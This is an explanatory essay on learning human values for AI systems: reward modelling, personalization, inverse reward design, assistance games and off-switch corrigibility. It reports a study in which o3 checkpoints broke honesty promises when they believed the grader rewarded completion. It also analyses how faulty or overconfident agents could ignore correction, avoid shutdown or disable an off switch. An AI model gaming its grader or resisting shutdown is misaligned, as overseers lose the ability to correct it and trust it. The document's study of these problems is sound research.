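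Like information gain, the rule does not take the decision into account, but developers rarely know in advance which responses the policy will have to choose between. *RewardUQ* also simplifies $V$ by weighting all past comparisons equally, instead of giving more weight to near ties. Updating $V$ after each answer then takes little computation, but the result is no longer the usual Laplace approximation.

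### Graded and timed answers

Some developers ask raters how much better a response is, with labels such as "significantly better" and "slightly better". Touvron and colleagues used these labels in 2023 for Meta's Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin $m$ from the reward difference in the loss:

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-) - m)}}$$

A stronger label has a larger margin, which pushes the two rewards further apart. If the margin $m$ were fixed, the loss would be the same as for a strict answer in the "about equal" model, with $m$ as the just noticeable difference. But here the margin depends on the answer, so, unlike in ordered logit, the implied probabilities of the possible answers need not add up to 1.

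Margins seem to have little practical benefit. In Duan and colleagues' tests with 40,000 comparisons, a margin raised RewardBench accuracy from 64.5% to 66.1% for Gemma 2B and lowered it from 75.7% to 72.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

Developers can also look for signs of strong preferences without asking. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response times, which tend to be shorter when the preference is clear. Because some raters are faster than others, the method compares response times only within groups, such as answers from the same rater. It sorts each group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and fits rewards that make this order likely. If $s_j$ is the reward difference in the $j$th strongest of $k$ comparisons, the probability of the order is

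$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{s_i}}$$

The 1 in the denominator represents a comparison with no difference in reward, which every real comparison should outrank. With one comparison per group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability. ResponseRank needs only the order of the response times, not a formula that links seconds to reward.

In simulations, the method matched an ordinary reward model with 61–83% of the data, but response times worked poorly on real data. Kaufmann and colleagues used comparisons of language model responses that 227 crowdworkers had made, with four workers for each pair. The workers had also explained their choices and rated several qualities separately, which probably hid any link between response time and strength of preference. Using the strength of preference they stated, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy on RewardBench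 2 by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The best signal was agreement among the four workers, which raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Measuring agreement is expensive, though, unless a developer already has several people judge each pair. It also shows how widely people share a preference, not how strongly each person holds it. Agreement would be perfect even if everyone only slightly preferred flat A to flat C.

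### Raters who want different things

Pooling feedback from raters hides differences in their preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes one user who prefers formal responses and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model gives both kinds of response about the same reward and satisfies neither user.

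Suppose half the people comparing flats A and B give quiet a weight of 0.8 and half give it 0.2. Together they choose A half the time, so the single weight that best fits their choices is 0.5, and everyone gets flat C. C is worth 6 points to each person, but each could have had a flat worth 7.6. If 80% give quiet the higher weight, the group chooses A 79% of the time. The best-fitting weight is then 0.595, and everyone gets A, which is worth 3.4 points to the minority.

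When raters disagree but the model assumes they share one weight, adding raters only narrows the posterior around a weight that nobody has. A model can represent the disagreement with several preference types or a separate set of weights for each person. Even then, a developer who trains a single policy for everyone has to decide how to weigh one group's interests against another's, a choice that cannot be determined from comparison data.

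### Learning one person's weights

Reward factorization gives each user their own weights but lets all users share the same features. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write user $i$'s reward as

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(x, y)$$

This is the weighted sum from the flats example, with learned features $\phi_j$ as the scores and weights $\lambda_{ij}$ that may be negative. The program first learns the features from many users' comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which requires far fewer answers. It chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible, and it can generate two new responses for that question.

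When a reward model learns its features, the weights on them have no fixed meaning. Replacing two features, such as formality and length, with mixtures of the two leaves every reward unchanged if all users' weights are adjusted to match. A user's weights therefore cannot be read as priorities until someone interprets the features.

In tests with simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers per user, adding features beyond the sixth brought little improvement. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and then showed them 15 more pairs, each containing a response from GPT-4o and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

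This is encouraging, especially since the features came entirely from simulated users. But the study did not include responses adapted to somebody else's weights, so some of the adapted responses may have won because they had features most people like.

Lee and colleagues found that the method can also do worse than pooling. On simulated users with very diverse preferences, it predicted 94.4% of choices correctly for users in the training data, compared with 90.3% for a pooled reward model. For new users, it predicted 81.1% correctly, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model. Estimating each new person's weights separately, from little data, apparently reduced accuracy more than personalization improved it.

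The paper's own method, VRF, represents each user by a probability distribution and learns common patterns across users, much like a prior from earlier decision-makers. It reached 95.1% for new users in the same test. Its advantage over pooling was much smaller on PRISM, a set of real people's conversations with language models, where VRF scored 61.6% and pooling scored 60.2%. VRF's predicted probabilities were better calibrated than the pooled model's in three of four tests.

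VRF calculates one set of weights for each user rather than a full posterior over the weights, and it measures uncertainty by how much the weighted features disagree about a pair. Even if a user's weight on quiet were known to be exactly 0.5, VRF would treat the comparison between A and C as uncertain, because A is better on quiet and worse on the commute. Its formula would raise the predicted probability of choosing A from 38% to 45%.

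#### Before the first answer

Other systems try to start with better information about a new user. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) asks a language model what trade-offs a person is likely to make, such as how much they would pay for an improvement, and converts the answer into a prior. On seven datasets, this prior was more accurate than an uninformed one before the user had answered any questions. It was about as useful as survey data from 6 to 40 people. Most of the benefit came from the language model's knowledge of the task, not of the individual. The model also greatly understated its uncertainty, so a program that used its estimates directly would learn too slowly from people who differed from the guess.

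*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) presents a method that learns from earlier users which preferences tend to go together, then asks new users directly about selected criteria. Asking directly avoids inferring everything from pairs of long responses, and it suits simple questions, such as whether someone wants examples in an explanation.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) uses only pairwise answers and chooses each pair during the conversation. It assumes that the features are known and that all users answer with the same known precision. The second assumption is doubtful for real users.

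### What a posterior over rewards does not fix

All these methods are meant to make the reward more accurate, but they do not determine why a trained policy earns it. A policy might give honest answers because its developers want honesty, or because it has learned that its grader rewards honesty. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both policies behave the same way and receive the same reward, so better reward estimates cannot distinguish them.

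Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this difference by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

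| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour thus depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was similar on 14 coding tests, where the preferences concerned harmless matters such as quotation mark style. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the model's tendency to side with one of them changed little over training.

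These versions of o3 came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the released model. The graders in the documents were also automated checks of completed tasks, not reward models fitted to human comparisons. But the problem does not depend on the type of grader. If a policy has learned to seek a high score from whatever grades it, replacing one reward with a posterior mean only changes which score it seeks. A penalty for uncertain rewards could make some forms of cheating less rewarding, but training would still reward a policy that behaves well only when it expects to be graded.

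## Other evidence about values and agents that act on it

Besides answering questions, people show what they want through the flat they rent now, the changes they make to a shortlist and the weights they write down. A program can use all of this evidence to update the same posterior, as long as it has a response model for each kind.

### Treating behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a recipe for such response models. The designer first specifies the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options the person had, including those that nobody listed. The designer then specifies a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into behaviour whose utility the program can calculate. The probability that someone with weights $w$ chooses option $c$ is

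$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[u(\xi; w)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[u(\xi; w)]\big)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a course of behaviour, such as the path of a robot's arm, and $\gamma$ is the precision for this kind of evidence. The average matters only when an option fits several courses of behaviour. If the options are two flats, the formula reduces to the logistic model of a pairwise answer.

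| Evidence | Options the person had | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two options shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping there or carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All behaviour that fits the instruction, equally likely |
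| Hand-written reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the situations the designer had in mind |

The options that the person passed up matter because they appear in the denominator of the choice's likelihood. The instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with wanting a robot that never moves, but someone who wanted that would probably have told it to stay put.

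A ranking is a series of choices. Someone who ranks the flats A, C, B has chosen A from all three and then C from the remaining two. The likelihood of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these two choices. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal priors on the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the posterior probabilities are 0.002, 0.182 and 0.816, compared with 0.010, 0.333 and 0.657 after the single answer "A over B".

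### A demonstration and a comparison

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrated behaviour is roughly optimal. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and finds good behaviour. The Bayesian version keeps a posterior over reward functions.

Suppose that when the person last moved, three flats just like A, B and C were on the market, and they rented the one like C. With $\gamma = 1$, the probability of that choice is 0.166, 0.452 and 0.166 under the three weights, so the posterior becomes 0.212, 0.577 and 0.212. The program then asks for a comparison, and the person answers "A over B". If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the weights, the program multiplies this posterior by the likelihood of the answer and normalizes, which gives 0.006, 0.577 and 0.417. Flat A now has an expected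 utility of 6.36, so the program recommends it over C, but by a much smaller margin than it would after the comparison alone. The order of the two pieces of evidence does not affect the posterior.

The result depends on which flats the program assumes were on the market. If the flat like B was no longer available, renting C shows only that the person preferred it to A. The posterior before the comparison would then be 0.541, 0.362 and 0.098, and the program would recommend B. Jeon and colleagues point out that the program may get an implicit set of options wrong because it never observes that set.

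Demonstrations can also mislead because people are bad at giving them or want a machine to behave differently than they do. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

### A robot that learns from both

Bıyık and colleagues built DemPref, a system that forms a prior from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. They first tested it on simulated people, who gave demonstrations by planning with their true weights. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref estimated the weights as accurately as comparisons alone did after 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. In the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than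 one.

In a study with a real robot arm, 15 participants each trained the robot once with Bayesian IRL, using five demonstrations given by keyboard, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The arm had to get close to a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay low, and the researchers tested it in a different layout from the one used in training. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred to use that system again, both by statistically significant margins. The IRL robot often did not reach for the goal because it had learned to weight obstacle avoidance too heavily.

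Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations. It had no condition with comparisons alone, so the evidence for adding a demonstration to comparisons comes from the simulations.

DemPref's formula for demonstrations also leaves out the denominator, although the denominator depends on the weights. In the flats example, this omission would make renting flat C completely uninformative, because C is worth 6 points under every weight. The choice is informative because of how good the other flats would have been.

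It makes sense to collect demonstrations first, since the program can then use them to choose its questions. In simulated grid worlds with 50 different true reward functions, Jeon and colleagues let a program pick whichever kind of evidence would narrow down the reward function most. Demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. Using both led to lower regret than using demonstrations alone, and took fewer rounds than using comparisons alone.

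### A hand-written reward as evidence

Someone who writes down a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written function as an observation about the true one. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights and $\tilde M$ is the environment the designer had in mind, the response model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[u(\xi; w) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)]\big)$$

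where $\pi$ describes how a system with the written weights would behave in that environment. A designer is thus likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, whether or not they are the true weights.

Suppose the person considers writing a weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 on quiet, checks which of the three flats each weight would select, and writes 0.8. The weights select B, C and A respectively, so writing 0.8 is the same evidence as choosing A from the three flats. The posterior probabilities of the three weights are 0.011, 0.247 and 0.742, whereas a program that took the written weight literally would assign probability 1 to 0.8.

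The difference is larger for criteria that the person left out. If all three flats were equally bright, adding a weight for light would not have changed any utility difference between them, so the posterior for that weight stays at the prior. Under a literal reading, the weight would be zero and a dark flat would be no worse than a bright one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. A simulated designer rewarded a robot for reaching a target and preferring dirt to grass, on a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. The robot that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than one that maximised the written reward, even when it had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. All methods did much worse when the designer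 wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's output. The robot that maximised the written reward did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer a linear reward on the raw numbers from behaviour planned with the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers.

With linear rewards, maximising expected reward uses only the posterior mean, which does not make the robot cautious. The researchers instead had the robot plan for the worst of a sample of weights from the posterior. This also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold in their example. The worst case also depends on where each candidate reward function has its zero, which is similar to the common-scale problem in recommendations. Of the reference points they tried, the average behaviour in the training environment worked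 best. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key, because the robot could then find out about lava and gold instead of avoiding both.

A designer can also write a separate reward for each of several environments. *Inverse Reward Design* treats one such reward as evidence about the true reward, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several as observations of the same true reward. The 2018 paper found that this made the designer's work easier and led to better behaviour.

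### Assistance games

A recommendation leaves the final decision to the person. A program that signs the lease itself can do harm directly, but its actions also give the person something to respond to. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. It consists of:

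- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, whose parameter $\theta$ only the human knows
- a prior over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know
- a discount factor for later rewards

The human and the robot receive the same reward, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

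The best joint strategy solves a POMDP, the model Boutilier used to plan several questions ahead. The robot only needs to track the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. In this game, however, the human also considers how their actions will affect that posterior, so they may act to teach the robot.

For example, suppose a human makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$. The human can make two of one kind or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, the robot will conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9, while after a mixed pair it will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make the mixed pair, which gives up 0.02 points at first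 and gains 4.1 from the robot's choice. In the best joint strategy, the human makes a mixed pair whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). A human who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Ordinary IRL assumes that demonstrators are simply doing the task well, so it can misread demonstrations meant to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 sets of reward parameters, and the robot did better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster exact method that also allows for imperfectly rational humans. In its solutions, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's behaviour as teaching.

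Real people have not agreed on a strategy with the robot beforehand. If a person makes two staples, a robot that assumes the person is teaching it would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.446. That conclusion would be wrong for a person whose $\theta$ is 0.49 and who was making what they liked best.

### Why an uncertain agent lets itself be switched off

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the goal can instead give the agent a reason to let a person switch it off. In the game, the agent can take an action with unknown utility $U$, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

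Suppose the person knows $U$ and chooses rationally. They allow the action when $U$ is positive, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than $U$ or 0, whatever the value of $U$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The gain from waiting is the difference between the two sides, which equals

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-U, 0)]\big\}$$

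The value of letting the person decide is positive whenever the program gives some probability to both $U > 0$ and $U < 0$. The person's decision is information about the sign of $U$, so this is the same result as for free questions, which never have a negative EVOI.

Suppose the person has reserved flat C, and the program can sign a lease for flat A instead. $U$ is A's utility minus 6, which is −2.6, −0.5 or 1.6 under the three weights. After the answer "A over B", the expected utility is 0.86 for signing at once and 1.05 for waiting. Waiting gains 0.19 because the person will stop the program if their weight on quiet is 0.2 or 0.5.

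People also make mistakes when they decide whether to stop a program. If they allow the action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\gamma U})$, the gain shrinks and can become negative:

| Program's belief | Rational person | γ = 2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "A over B" | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| After "A over B" and "A over C" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Certain that the weight is 0.8 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.27 |

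Where the gain is negative, the program does better by signing without asking. The gain falls down each column as the program becomes more certain, and along each row as the person becomes less reliable. For a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(\text{correction})$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'$ is its slope, and a correction is a decision against the program's best guess. The second term is what corrections would cost if they were unrelated to $U$. The first is the benefit of their being related to it.

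Sometimes an agent should not defer. The paper's example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not enough, since in the first row of the table ($\gamma = 1$) the program is uncertain and still signs.

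A designer could make the program defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the program would then make worse choices. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the program was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior.

### When the model of the person's values is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the result assumes a correct model, while an off switch is most needed when the model is wrong. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 points if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. The two values of $\theta$ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates +54 instead of −50.

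The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person advises, because it rates that action higher under both values of $\theta$. In 5% of cases it does so when $\theta = 1$, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, nothing the person does can make the game's expected value positive. Adding a shutdown instruction that the system can ignore does not help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it.

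Hard-coding the shutdown helps. The person can recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else, which yields 0.9 points on average. But if a faulty system can avoid the situations in which the person can shut it down, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes a correct system shut down too. A reward that exactly compensates for shutdown leaves the system indifferent to it, so even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the system avoid it.

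Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same failure. In the flats example, a program whose prior assigns zero probability to the weights 0.2 and 0.5 is certain that A is better than C. If the person says "don't sign", the program must treat the refusal as a mistake, however many times they repeat it. Carey's games use invented numbers, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

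Making the model broad enough to include the truth would reduce the problem, but Carey argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations that can contain errors. Milli and colleagues proposed that a system should check how well its model predicts the person's recommendations, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is a system that predicts every recommendation correctly but cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and takes the bad action each time.

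Carey would rather rely on a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even if the rest of the system is faulty, and gives the system no incentive to disable it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes something similar, with separate rewards for safety that take strict priority over the reward for the task. It proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all of a standard set of requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a certain type, where the agent can tamper with its own reward. An agent that aims to maximise the person's actual utility, as in an assistance game, would have no incentive to tamper with its reward, but it still depends on having the right model of that utility.

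### When there is nothing left to learn

A second objection applies even if the model is right. The program defers only because the person's decision is informative, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can about their values. This is the problem of fully updated deference. In the last row of the table, a program that is certain of the weight gains nothing by deferring to a rational person and does worse by deferring to a fallible one. The program might also stop deferring much earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a program with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

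If the posterior is right, ignoring the person at that point gives them what they want more often than obeying would. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's, because a program certain of the wrong values has no more reason to defer than one certain of the right ones. It also matters to people who want the final say over their own lease even when a program would choose better.

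*The Off-Switch Game* itself suggests a partial reply, that the person may have information the program lacks. Suppose the program is certain that the weight on quiet is 0.8, but there is a 5% chance that flat A has damp, which the person would notice at the viewing and which would reduce $U$ to −6. Signing at once then has an expected utility of 1.22. Waiting for a rational person's decision raises this to 1.52, and waiting for someone with a precision of 1 still gives 1.26. So there can be a good reason to wait even when the program has perfect information about someone's values. That reason also disappears if the program gains more information about the flat than the person has.

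The remaining option is to require the program to defer whatever it believes, as with Carey's shutdown module or the strictly prioritised safety rewards. A fallible person will then sometimes stop a program that was right. In the flats example, this loses 0.27 points when the precision is 1 and the program is certain. That small loss is worth accepting if there is a real chance that the program's certainty is misplaced.

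### Assistance games for language models

For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve except for small problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents a method that scales further and tests it on a game in which an assistant helps a person build structures in Minecraft without being told the design. Assistants trained in the game did better than those trained roughly as developers usually train language models after pretraining.

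The paper only sketches how to extend this to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and the hidden parameter would be a description of the user's task, drawn from a large collection. A second language model would see that description and judge the result. The paper argues that this reduces the incentive to deceive, since fooling the simulated user wouldn't help if the judge knew the real task. The assistant could still learn to please the judge, as the late version of o3 did with its supposed grader.

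*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) deals with goals that nobody can list in advance and that change during a conversation. It represents uncertainty as a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language, so people can read the candidate goals and their probabilities, unlike the learned features of a reward model. The method doesn't need a fixed list of criteria like the one that left out light in the flats example, but the language model still has to generate a goal before it can assign it any probability.

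*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to help people reach situations in which they have many choices, without inferring their goals. In practice, the assistant learns to write predictable text until the likelihood a language model assigns to the whole passage drops below a threshold, and leaves the rest to the programmer. In the flats example, the equivalent would be to fill in the forms and book all three viewings. This needs no posterior over the weights, but it doesn't help the person choose between A and C.
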